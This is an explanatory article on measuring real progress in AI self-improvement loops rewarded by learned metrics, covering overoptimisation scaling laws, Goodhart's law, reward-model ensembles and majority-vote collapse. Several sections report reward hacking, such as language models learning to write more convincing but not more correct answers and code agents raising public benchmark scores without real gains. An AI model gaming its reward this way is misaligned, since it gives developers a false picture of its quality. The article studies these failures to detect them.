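# Measuring progress in self-improvement loops rewarded by an imperfect learned metric

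## What is a self-improvement loop with a learned reward, and what counts as improvement?

A self-improvement loop changes an AI system, scores the changed version, keeps it if the score is better, and repeats from the version it kept. The system can be a language model, an agent (a language model with tools and instructions, working through a task over many steps) or a robot's control policy. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines such a loop as one that runs without people labelling or correcting anything and in which each round builds on what earlier rounds produced. Other models may help as critics or graders.

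People have speculated about machines that design better machines since the 1960s, but most of the practical work is very new. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) gathered 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, 74% of them from 2026, though the search favoured recent work. It defines self-improvement as a system helping to produce a better version of itself or its outputs, where "better" means better according to some evaluator.

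If the evaluator is a proof checker, a higher score means more correct proofs. Often, though, the evaluator is a learned metric, also called the proxy. This is a trained or approximate evaluator whose score stands in for true quality, which is the expected performance the developers care about, on the tasks they care about. The proxy's score can rise for many rounds while the system gets no better.

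### One round

Each round starts with the incumbent, the version the loop currently keeps. The loop proposes one or more candidates to replace it, such as retrained weights, a reworded prompt or edited agent code, and scores their outputs. It uses the scores to pick the best candidate or to train on the best outputs, then decides whether the result replaces the incumbent.

A loop can use a score in two ways, to choose which outputs the model learns from and to judge whether the new version is better than the old one. In most loops the same judge supplies the score for both, as Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keep or Roll Back?*, a study of robot arms and self-driving policies. The score is then weak evidence of improvement, because training has already pushed the system towards whatever the judge scores highly. Mistakes also carry over into later rounds, because each version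 that the loop keeps collects the data for the next.

Self-improvement loops differ in what they change. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, divide an agent into the weights of its model and the scaffold around it, which consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Retraining the weights is slow and costly, and it affects the model's behaviour everywhere, while scaffold edits are quick and easier to undo.

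### Where the score comes from

A learned reward is useful when scoring against the truth is impossible or impractical. Some tasks have no correct answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prints two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish, and no answer key can settle which is better. Other tasks have a correct answer, but expert labels are expensive and hard to collect at scale. Yang and colleagues add that as models approach human level in a field, human feedback may no longer carry enough information to improve them further. Physical systems take time to test. When Huang and colleagues compared two versions of a driving policy on a real van, the main result rested on six pairs of drives along a curving route, with a safety driver aboard.

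Developers therefore fall back on substitutes. A reward model is a model that gives an output a numerical score, after training on pairs of answers in which somebody marked one as preferred. The usual recipe, as Lambert sets it out, assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer *i* to answer *j* depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(*i* preferred to *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j))

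A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Adding ten to every score would not change any prediction, so a reward of 3.2 is meaningful only relative to other scores.

A judge is a model that scores or accepts outputs. It is usually a language model with written grading instructions, and sometimes a classifier trained to grade. Judges became popular largely because human preference data is expensive. Lambert notes that prompted judges still tend to score lower than dedicated reward models on benchmarks built to test reward models.

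Majority vote takes even fewer resources. The loop samples many answers to one question from the same model, treats the most common answer as correct, and rewards the answers that match it. It uses no outside information, so if the model makes the same mistake most of the time, the loop rewards that mistake.

Chen, Wang and Qu rank proof checkers as the most reliable of these signals, followed by tests that run the program, then learned judges and reward models, and finally a model's own confidence or self-agreement, which includes majority vote. They observe that the loops with the strongest demonstrated gains tend to use signals near the top of this ranking, though they call this a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law. The reliable signals cover few tasks, and only the least reliable cover nearly all of them.

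### Three forms of the loop

The most studied form of the loop updates a model's weights. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a reward model or judge scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Preference optimisation achieves a similar result in fewer steps. It takes pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected, and adjusts the weights directly to favour the preferred one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best-known method of this kind. An even simpler method is to sample perhaps 10 to 30 answers per question, keep the top-scoring ones and fine-tune the model on those.

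Best-of-N sampling omits the fine-tuning step. The system generates N answers, scores them and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the model's weights. This selection can still exploit errors in the metric, because a larger N gives more chances of finding an answer that the scorer overrates.

Training against a learned score can carry a model a long way from where it began, so developers usually charge for the distance. They maximise

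average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's behaviour has moved. To compute it, take outputs from the new model, and for each one take the logarithm of its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the starting model; the average of these is the KL divergence. It is zero if nothing has changed. A large β holds the model close to its starting point and a small β gives the optimiser more room. Researchers also use KL as a ruler for how hard a loop has optimised, which makes it possible to plot true quality against optimisation and see where the curve turns down.

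A loop of this form doesn't need a separate reward model. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3 language models answer grade-school mathematics questions and judge their own answers without seeing a reference solution, then trained them by DPO to prefer the answers they had accepted. In the main experiment, the acceptance rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while the share of correct answers stayed near 0.20. Accuracy was this low because Zhou deliberately suppressed the model's reasoning.

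Other loops leave the model's weights unchanged and rewrite the text or code around it. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested a simple version. In each round, a model receives its current instruction, a description of the task and four examples of failures, and writes four new versions of the instruction. The loop scores each version on a selection set, the tasks used to decide which candidate to keep. The best new version replaces the current instruction only if it scores higher. Every round uses the same selection set. Hu and Tang scored answers against true labels instead of using a learned judge, so the remaining error in the scores comes from having few tasks. Their smallest selection sets had 16 questions, so one more correct answer raised the score by more than six percentage points.

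More ambitious systems apply the same step to an agent's program. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Chen, Wang and Qu survey, edits its own code, tests the edited versions on programming benchmarks and keeps an archive of them to build on.

The robot version of the loop has the same structure. In the simulated robot-arm experiments of Huang and colleagues, the policy attempts each task from 300 new starting conditions. A classifier labels each attempt a success or a failure, and the loop fine-tunes the policy on the attempts labelled successful. The loop then updates the classifier on those same labels, and either keeps the new policy or returns to the old one. In one generation, the classifier accepted 65 of the policy's 196 failures, many of them incorrect placements that looked right. Any failure the classifier accepts during data collection becomes a demonstration for the next policy to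 copy.

Systems differ in how they judge attempts and which data they keep for training. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes SOAR, which also retrains only on attempts judged successful, but its judge is a fixed vision-language model, so the standard stays the same as the policy changes. *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) filters more finely. When the policy gets stuck, a corrective skill takes over, and training uses only the accepted repair segments from attempts that a judge confirms as complete. This excludes the policy's own actions and failed repairs, but models still decide which repairs worked.

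### True quality, error and two kinds of gain

A little notation makes the possible failures easier to separate. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, write the score that a loop gives to a candidate *c* as

r(c) = u(c) + e(c)

where u(c) is true quality and e(c) is error. They define u as the expected score on a stated range of tasks under a fixed evaluation budget. The budget matters, because a version that gets ten attempts per question will usually beat one that gets a single attempt, whether or not anything about the system has improved.

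The error includes both systematic bias, such as a judge's tendency to overrate long, plausible or self-generated answers, and noise, such as the effect of which questions happened to be in the selection set. Adding questions reduces the noise but not the bias.

The reported gain is the final score minus the initial score on the signal that the loop itself uses. Substituting the formula for each score gives

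reported gain = [u(final) − u(initial)] + [e(final) − e(initial)]

The first bracket is the improvement the developers want. The second is what Hu and Tang call the overstatement. A constant error doesn't affect the measured gain. If a judge overrates every version by ten points, the ten points cancel. But an error that grows between the first version and the last inflates the measured gain, and a loop tends to make errors grow because it keeps candidates with a high r, which can come from a high u or a high e.

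Estimating the first bracket alone requires an audit, which is an evaluation whose tasks and grader played no part in the loop's choices. The audited gain is the final score minus the initial score on that audit. This gain is also an estimate with its own errors, and if the audit's grader shares the judge's biases, it will repeat part of the overstatement. Many studies lack even separate tasks, which are easier to arrange than a separate grader. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement, and only 60% reported results on tasks that had played no part in any selection.

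Subtracting an audited gain from a reported one makes sense only if both are on the same scale or a fixed linear conversion links them. Acceptance rates and accuracy are both percentages of answers, so they are easy to compare. Raw reward-model scores need a linear conversion, because one that preserves only the order of the candidates leaves the size of a gain undefined. If a loop retrains its own judge, its scores from rounds two and five come from different versions of the judge and may not be comparable. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring the old and new policies with the same version of the judge.

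In these terms, a loop has improved a system if u(final) is greater than u(initial). Neither a long list of accepted changes nor a rising curve of r is enough to show this. The definition covers only the finished system, so separate experiments are needed to test whether a fresh run of the loop would produce the gain again, and whether the loop has become better at making improvements.

### From 60% to 75%

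In an invented example, a language model answers questions and a judge accepts or rejects each answer. The judge accepts 60% of the answers before the loop runs and 75% afterwards. The reported gain is 15 percentage points, and at least four things could have produced it.

The model may have raised the judge's score by answering more questions correctly on the tasks the developers care about. If the judge's error is the same size before and after, the entire 15-point gain reflects real improvement.

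The gain may instead come from lucky selection. The loop tried many candidates on a limited set of questions and kept the one with the highest score, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. This can happen even if the judge is perfectly accurate. If the judge scores the same two versions on a fresh set of questions, part of the gain will disappear.

The 15 points could also come from the judge accepting more wrong answers. The loop may have retrained the judge and made it more lenient. Or the judge may be unchanged, but the answers have become more fluent or confident, so it accepts a larger share of the wrong ones. In Zhou's experiment, wrong answers did become more convincing. This is reward hacking, behaviour that raises the learned metric without doing the intended task better. Testing on fresh questions doesn't expose it, because the same judge makes the same mistakes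 on them. Detecting it requires true labels or a grader that doesn't share the judge's weakness.

The last possibility is a real gain confined to the loop's own tasks. Even a flawless grader would score the model higher on those tasks, but the improvement does not carry over to the tasks it was meant for. Huang and colleagues separate this "transfer gap" from judge error by scoring each new policy three ways: with the loop's judge on the loop's data, with the true score on the loop's data, and with the true score on conditions the loop never saw. In one set of driving runs, the new policies did better on the loop's frames and worse in an unfamiliar city. Even a judge with no error on the loop's data would have kept 8 of those 15 policies. A more accurate judge therefore does not solve this problem, and only testing on new tasks can reveal it.

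Several of these can occur in the same loop. The 15-point rise could be 5 points of real improvement, 4 of luck and 6 from accepting more wrong answers. It could also be a real loss of 3 points offset by 18 points of added error. The two acceptance rates are the same in every case, so telling the cases apart requires knowing how often the judge accepts a wrong answer before and after the loop.

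## What happens to true quality as the metric is optimised harder?

Early in a loop, a higher score on the learned metric usually means better outputs. As the loop keeps optimising, the gains in true quality shrink, and beyond some point quality falls while the score keeps rising, which is called overoptimisation. Finding where it starts requires measuring true quality at many points along the run. If humans do the grading, each point needs many labels because quality differs so little between neighbouring points.

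### A stand-in for human judgement

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human judgements by using a model instead. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold reward model, as the truth. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, and could compute the gold score at any stage for almost nothing.

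One of their prompts was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 sampled answers, the proxy scored a sponge highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, the top-scoring answer was a sentence about tornadoes and swirling debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. But results for single prompts are erratic. Out of 30,000, the proxy's top-scoring answer was about potholes, and the gold model scored it above the sponge, which shows that the gold model is also an imperfect judge of riddles. The clean curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

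The horizontal axis of those curves is d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting one. For best-of-N sampling the divergence depends only on N:

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Setting the starting model's gold score to zero, Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas fit the gold score R:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

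Here α sets how fast the gold score climbs and β sets how strongly the curve bends back down, and each method has its own values of both. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but the finite-slope alternatives tested extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

The best-of-N formula also accurately predicted gold scores outside the range of data used to choose it. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data up to N = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural), and only afterwards tested it at N = 60,000, about 10 nats.

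Larger proxies were less prone to overoptimisation. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every proxy size, while β shrank as the proxy grew. A bigger reward model therefore delays the fall in gold score without making the early climb steeper. More preference data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many distinct comparisons helped, but going over the same data four times did not.

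The size of the language model had little effect on overoptimisation. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly identical.

### Where the peak lies

To find the top of each curve, set its slope to zero. For best-of-N the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), its height is α²/(4β), and the whole gain has gone at d = α/β, twice the peak distance. (A figure caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but that is its location.)

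For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β ln d − β. It reaches zero at

d\* = e^(α/β − 1)

and substituting this back gives a peak height of βd\*. The gold score returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), which is e ≈ 2.72 times the peak distance.

In a reinforcement-learning run with invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at about 1.8 at d\* = e^1.5 ≈ 4.5, and the gain falls back to zero at d ≈ 12.2.

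| Distance relative to the peak | d | KL | Gold score | Share of peak gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.2 | 5 | 1.52 | 85% |
| At the peak | 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 | 100% |
| 1.5 times | 6.7 | 45 | 1.60 | 89% |
| Twice | 9.0 | 80 | 1.10 | 61% |
| 2.72 times | 12.2 | 148 | 0 | 0% |

The last column is the same for any α and β. Stopping at half the ideal distance loses 15% of the available gain, while going to twice that distance loses 39%, so a developer who is unsure where the peak is should lean towards stopping early. Developers will usually be unsure, because d\* depends exponentially on α/β. If β were 0.3 instead of 0.4, the peak would move from 4.5 to 10.3.

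Best-of-N sampling is hard to push too far because the number of samples needed rises steeply with KL. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2, so the peak is at d = 2.5, or KL = 6.25. Reaching it takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. The gain would fall back to zero at KL = 25, which would take around 200 billion samples. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. In these experiments, without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew about in proportion to the steps and nothing stopped the run from passing the peak.

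The two methods also use KL at very different rates, so a KL that is safe for one is not safe for the other. Their gold scores look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score instead, though reinforcement learning peaks somewhat higher.

Gao and colleagues found that the usual KL penalty didn't move the peak in the gold score. A larger penalty made the run settle at a shorter KL distance, but the gold score at any given distance was the same with or without it. The proxy score at that distance was higher with the penalty, so the gap between the two scores widened. In their setup, the penalty had the same effect as early stopping, though they cautioned that the result might be sensitive to training settings.

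### Shortfall and decline

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues use a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant to separate four ways this can happen, not all of which make the curve of true quality against optimisation bend downwards.

Regressional Goodhart is what happens when the error e in r = u + e is pure noise, independent of true quality u. If both are normally distributed, and the noise averages zero, then

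expected u = average u + (r − average r) × Var(u) / (Var(u) + Var(e))

When true quality and noise have equal variances, a candidate's true quality is, on average, half as far above the mean as its score. A candidate that scores 2 points above average is about 1 point better, and one that scores 4 above is about 2 better. Expected true quality therefore rises more slowly than the score but never falls, so more selection always helps at least a little. The measured gold scores did fall, so the cause must have been either noise with a different distribution or another form of Goodhart's law.

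Gao and colleagues suspect that the main cause is extremal Goodhart. A reward model learns from the starting model's outputs, and optimisation pushes the new model towards outputs unlike those. If longer answers in the training data were always better, the proxy would learn to reward length. The optimised model would then write longer and longer answers, and the proxy would keep rewarding them well past the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to this effect, and infer the regressional part from the gap between the proxy's slope and α.

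In causal Goodhart, the rewarded feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers may tend to be both long and good, but padding an uninformative answer makes it longer without making it better. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" suggests that the effect would probably look much like regressional Goodhart, with true quality falling short of what the metric predicts. In adversarial Goodhart, the model actively manipulates the metric. The paper describes its own models as probably too weak to do this, and notes that its formulas might fail for models capable of it.

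Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, give a rough calculation that locates the turning point. Call an output's proxy advantage its proxy score minus the average for the same prompt. A small step of reinforcement learning makes each output more likely roughly in proportion to that advantage. The change in true quality is then proportional to

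average of (true score × proxy advantage) over the model's current outputs

True quality rises as long as the proxy and the truth broadly agree about which of the current outputs are better than average. It peaks when the correlation between them reaches zero, and falls once the correlation turns negative. A proxy can rank the starting model's answers well and still be useless 500 steps later, when the model has already fixed everything the proxy was right about and has only the proxy's mistakes left to exploit. This calculation is only a first approximation, and Ye and Benton saw true quality fall in some runs while the correlation was still positive.

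### How much optimisation the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean law for the effect of the amount of preference data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) offers one, in which the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence budget in nats.

The reasoning is surprisingly simple. Imagine a huge pool of possible responses whose true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and let each prompt make a fraction p of them relevant. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses, so on average at most 2pM of the relevant ones. About all the others the data contain no information, and choosing one of them gives an average reward. The best any method can do is to find the winner among those 2pM, and the expected maximum of that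 many draws from a bell curve grows only as the square root of a logarithm. The divergence budget sets a separate limit of σ√(2K). Together:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

With σ = 1, p = 0.01 and M = 100,000, the data allow a gain of at most 3.9. Ten times as many comparisons raise this limit to 4.5, an increase of 14%.

In Gao's formulas, the peak in true quality depends on fitted coefficients that are hard to know in advance. Aouad and colleagues instead find that the KL budget K should grow like ln(pM), where M is the number of comparisons, which the developer can count. A smaller budget wastes information in the data, and a larger one brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. Each tenfold increase in comparisons therefore justifies about 2.3 more nats. For best-of-N sampling, where KL is close to ln N − 1, that means roughly ten times as many samples per prompt. Their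 guarantee of what is achievable is weaker than their upper limit, with √M in place of M. Going by the guarantee, ten times the data justifies only about three times as many samples.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they drew up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score over all values of N. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80% for √M and 57% for a straight line in M. With noisy labels, ln M fitted slightly better than √(ln M) for that proxy. This is strong evidence that returns to data are roughly logarithmic, but weaker evidence for the exact shape of the curve.

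The theory gives a ceiling on K but doesn't predict how fast true quality falls once K exceeds it. The experiments used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates an ideal form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They never trained a model against the proxy. Whether K ~ ln(pM) is a good rule for real training runs, or with real human preferences, is still open. The overlap between what different prompts need, p, is also hard to measure. The rule is useful for deciding how to change a budget when the data grow, but not for setting the first budget.

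### Several reward models at once

Scoring outputs with several proxies may help if the trouble is that a single proxy overrates particular outputs. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest of the five, and the mean minus a constant times the variance of the scores, which penalises disagreement. Taking the lowest score avoids overrating an output as long as at least one of the five models doesn't overrate it. The mean offers less protection, since one very high score can pull it up.

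Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters, and in the more realistic runs they flipped 25% of the preference labels because human annotators disagree about that often. In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 answers, they saw no overoptimisation when they used the ensemble's lowest score or the disagreement penalty, but using the mean led to overoptimisation when labels were noisy. With 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

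Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The conservative scores reduced it, but did not eliminate it until Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a coefficient of 0.2 and noticeably lowered the gold score, as one would expect if a KL penalty acts mostly like early stopping.

These results are good, given that fine-tuning five copies of a small reward model takes far less compute than pretraining a bigger one. But five models with the same training data and the same pretrained base will share many mistakes, and combining their scores doesn't correct for an output that all five overrate. The finding of "no overoptimisation" also applies only up to 12,500 samples, or about 8.4 nats.

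### Does refreshing the metric help?

Developers can also update the metric during a self-improvement loop. After each round, they collect new labels on the current model's outputs and retrain the reward model, so that its training data includes the kind of output it must now score.

Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for this. Suppose a run covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round then covers d/k and contributes (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)). Adding up the k rounds gives

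R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

which is the old formula plus βd ln k. The derivation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances simply add up.

The formula's predictions depend heavily on those assumptions. It puts the best stopping point at k times the old distance, with k times the old gain. In the example above, four rounds would lift the peak from 1.8 to 7.2. This assumes that the loop can make the whole gain again after each refresh. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to hold only up to some maximum k, and left it for others to test.

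In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) put a 410-million-parameter language model through four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although a 7-billion-parameter gold model again supplied the feedback instead of humans. In each round, the current model gave two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model marked the better one. The researchers then trained a new 70-million-parameter proxy on these labels and ran reinforcement learning for 6,000 steps. They repeated nearly every variant with eight random seeds.

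Refreshing the proxy clearly helped. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once KL passed about 200, leaving the model worse than at the start. By the fourth round, the variants that restarted from the original model stayed above zero even at high KL. But the gains levelled off after about three rounds and came nowhere near fourfold, and some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every design Wolf and colleagues tried. Average scores also made the later proxies look better than they were. When they compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, Wolf and colleagues found that the two diverged again at high KL in every round.

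How the loop used its old data made a large difference. Training each new proxy on all the labels so far worked better than using only the newest labels or a fixed-size sample from every round. That fits the logarithmic law. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 2,000 doubles the data, but going from 3,000 to 4,000 adds only a third, so each refresh should help less than the one before. Part of the benefit of refreshing may simply come from having more labels. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds helped little with the small proxies and somewhat more with proxies of 160 million parameters.

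The starting point of each round mattered even more. The safest choice was to restart each round from the original model, using the improved proxy. Continuing from the latest model is closer to what Gao's formula describes and to what most self-improvement loops do. But the model then overoptimised in the first two rounds, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Blending the latest model's weights with those it had started the round from gave steady improvement, but still did worse than restarting, and the worst runs didn't recover.

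This isn't quite a fair test of the formula, in which each round covers only a fraction of the distance. Wolf and colleagues ran every round for a fixed number of steps, which took the first round far past the peak. Still, a better metric in round two does not undo the damage from round one, so a loop that builds on its own latest version has to stop each round in time. Restarting avoids this problem but discards whatever real progress the last version had made.

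### Stopping at the peak and asking an expert

Ye and Benton train against a proxy and, every 50 steps, collect about 100 expert scores of the current outputs. They stop training when the expert score has fallen by more than a standard deviation. The expert then writes feedback on new outputs, which they use to update the proxy before resuming training.

The researchers tested this on two tasks without answer keys. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in alignment research. In each task, a version of the model doing the writing served as the proxy, and a much stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert. For comparison, they trained each model directly on the order of 100,000 expert scores, then measured what fraction of that improvement a method needing fewer expert scores could recover.

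| Source of the reward | Stories: gain recovered | Stories: expert scores used | Research plans: gain recovered | Research plans: expert scores used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy with a plain prompt, stopped at its peak | 8% | only to find the peak | 39% | only to find the peak |
| Proxy with a grading rubric, rewritten after each stop | up to 35% | 50 times fewer | about 35% | 30 times fewer |
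| Proxy fine-tuned on expert feedback at intervals | about 80% | up to 20 times fewer | 100% | 10 times fewer |
| The same, with more feedback | 100% | 3 times fewer | – | – |

Rewriting the rubric after the first stop achieved little, because once the model had learned to satisfy one version, changing the prompt no longer made the proxy agree with the expert again. Fine-tuning the proxy restored agreement, and the fine-tuned proxies were robust enough that Ye and Benton updated them at fixed intervals without waiting for a fall.

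The proxy's training data also mattered. When they trained it on the expert's numerical scores alone, with as much data as in the largest fine-tuning run, it was overoptimised within 200 steps after every update. Overoptimisation took far longer when the training data included the expert's written reasoning. Scores alone don't include the reasons one story beat another, so the proxy may well learn to reward something that is easy to exploit.

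In the rubric method, most of the expert budget was spent on watching for the peak in true quality and choosing between candidate rubrics, not on teaching the proxy. Anyone planning to stop at the peak would need to budget for finding it. Each method had only one or two runs, and the point where overoptimisation began varied considerably between them. The "expert" was itself a language model, and training on its scores for too long made the outputs too alike, so Ye and Benton had to manually stop the runs used for comparison early. Recovering 100% therefore means matching what a model can gain from another imperfect judge.

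### When the metric is the model's own majority vote

Majority-vote training also refreshes its metric, and does so at every step. But the new labels come from the model that is being trained.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, by reinforcement learning on the majority vote of 32 answers per question. For comparison, they trained the same model on the true answers.

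At first, training on majority vote worked almost as well as training on true labels. On two of three training sets, both methods reached about the same peak accuracy on held-out competition problems, roughly double that of the starting model. On DAPO, the third and hardest set, with 17,398 problems, majority vote reached 75% of the accuracy that true labels eventually reached. Then, after about 400 to 600 steps, accuracy with majority vote collapsed, while training on true labels kept improving the model. When Shafayat and colleagues trained for longer on one of the easier sets, accuracy with majority vote collapsed there too.

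An invented example shows where the early success comes from. Suppose a model faces 100 maths questions. On 70 of them, it gives the right answer 60% of the time. On the other 30, it gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 20%. A single attempt is correct 48% of the time on average. If the model is then trained always to give its most common answer, it gets the 70 right and the 30 wrong, so accuracy rises to 70%. The model has learned no mathematics. It has only become more consistent, which raises accuracy because its most common answer was already right on most of the questions.

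He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, call this sharpening, and show that it applies to many rewards a model can compute from its own outputs, including its confidence in each word. These rewards all amplify what the model already prefers, which helps when its preferences are mostly right and hurts when they are mostly wrong. In their experiments, true quality rose and then fell under every such reward. The timing of the collapse varied between methods, but it depended more on the starting model than on engineering choices. They suggest using the number of steps before collapse as a quick test of how much a model would gain from training on true answers.

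Sharpening explains why the gains run out, but not why accuracy collapses. Accuracy can collapse because the metric rewards agreement between attempts, and the easiest way to agree every time is to give the same answer to every question. Shafayat and colleagues found that, after the collapse, the model produced near-random text followed by one stock answer, almost regardless of the question. The reward jumped to its maximum just as accuracy fell, and the KL divergence from the starting model also jumped.

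This is an unusually pure case of extremal Goodhart, because agreement was a fair sign of correctness among the starting model's answers but not among the answers it had moved to. A worse model also produces worse labels here, which creates a feedback loop that a fixed reward model doesn't have. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that the accuracy of the majority labels was already declining before performance dropped. In the same experiment, a run that left wrong labels out of the training signal stayed stable. This shows that the wrong labels caused the collapse, but it doesn't provide a fix, since leaving them out requires knowing the true answers.

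*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two errors in a majority label, and more votes fix only one of them. With few samples, the vote may miss the model's most likely answer, and extra samples correct this. If the model's most likely answer is itself wrong, extra samples make the vote more likely to return that answer.

Several changes delay or prevent the collapse by weakening the feedback. When Shafayat and colleagues took all their labels from the starting model and never updated them, training became stable and reached about the same accuracy, so constant relabelling had caused the instability and added little accuracy. Training only on the easiest third of the DAPO problems also held off the collapse, and developers can identify that third without true answers by checking how strongly the votes agree. Very small training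 sets seem safe as well. On a set of 30 problems, the model soon settles on an answer to each, so all attempts earn the same reward and there is no signal left to train on.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) targets the shortcut directly. The method still rewards attempts whose final answer is common, but it excludes the words of that answer from the training update, so the model can raise its reward only by changing the reasoning that leads there. This prevented the collapse in their runs. On Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy across nine benchmarks reached 43.3%, against 43.9% for training with true labels and 41.4% for ordinary majority vote. The majority-vote figure comes from the best checkpoint before the collapse, chosen on a validation set, so it overstates that method's accuracy at the end of training.

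Without any true labels, you cannot use the loop's own reward to choose when to stop training, because that reward is highest after the collapse. But you don't need many labels to choose well. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers, and stopped when accuracy on those peaked. At that point the model was also close to its best on every other test set.

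## How can reward hacking be told apart from improvement?

A developer can use a small set of tasks with known answers to check each change separately, as well as to pick a stopping point. The developer scores the system before and after the change with both the loop's own metric and a truer measure, such as hidden tests, expert labels or success at the finished task. Each change then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether each score improved.

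| Loop's metric | Truer measure | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | Improvement, or a hack that fools both measures |
| Rose | Flat or fell | Reward hacking, overfitting or noise |
| Flat or fell | Rose | An improvement that the loop would discard |
| Flat or fell | Flat or fell | The change didn't work |

The main number to track is the share of changes in the second row, the proxy-only gains. This share depends on which changes the total includes. If 50 of 100 changes raise the metric and 20 of those leave the truer measure flat, proxy-only gains are 20% of all changes but 40% of the ones the loop would keep.

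Few studies collect the data for this test. Only 10 of the 90 studies that Chen and colleagues examined report both scores for the same rounds. In a wider group of 114 studies, they found 24 in which gains on the loop's own signal carried over to an audit only partly or not at all. In one of these, most of the edits that a system called R²Flow accepted using reward-derived labels raised the training reward but lowered the held-out score.

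### Code agents on public and held-out tests

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper, applies the test to thousands of runs. Three frontier models, in five agent configurations, repeatedly rewrote code to improve its performance. The agents saw only their scores on a public set of evaluations, but the researchers also scored the code on a held-out set of more realistic tasks. On KernelBench, where the goal is to write faster programs for graphics processors, 73.8% of optimisations raised the public score without raising the held-out one. On ALE-Bench, which tests algorithm design, the figure was 46.8%.

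The share of gains that appeared only in the proxy score rose from 26.4% after 10 steps of optimisation to 57.8% after 100, which fits the curve of rising and then falling quality. The public score clearly became less trustworthy as the runs went on. But the paper counts all of these gains as reward hacking, and more attempts at the same public tests would also produce more lucky scores and more overfitting, so the count alone doesn't show how much of the increase was due to reward hacking.

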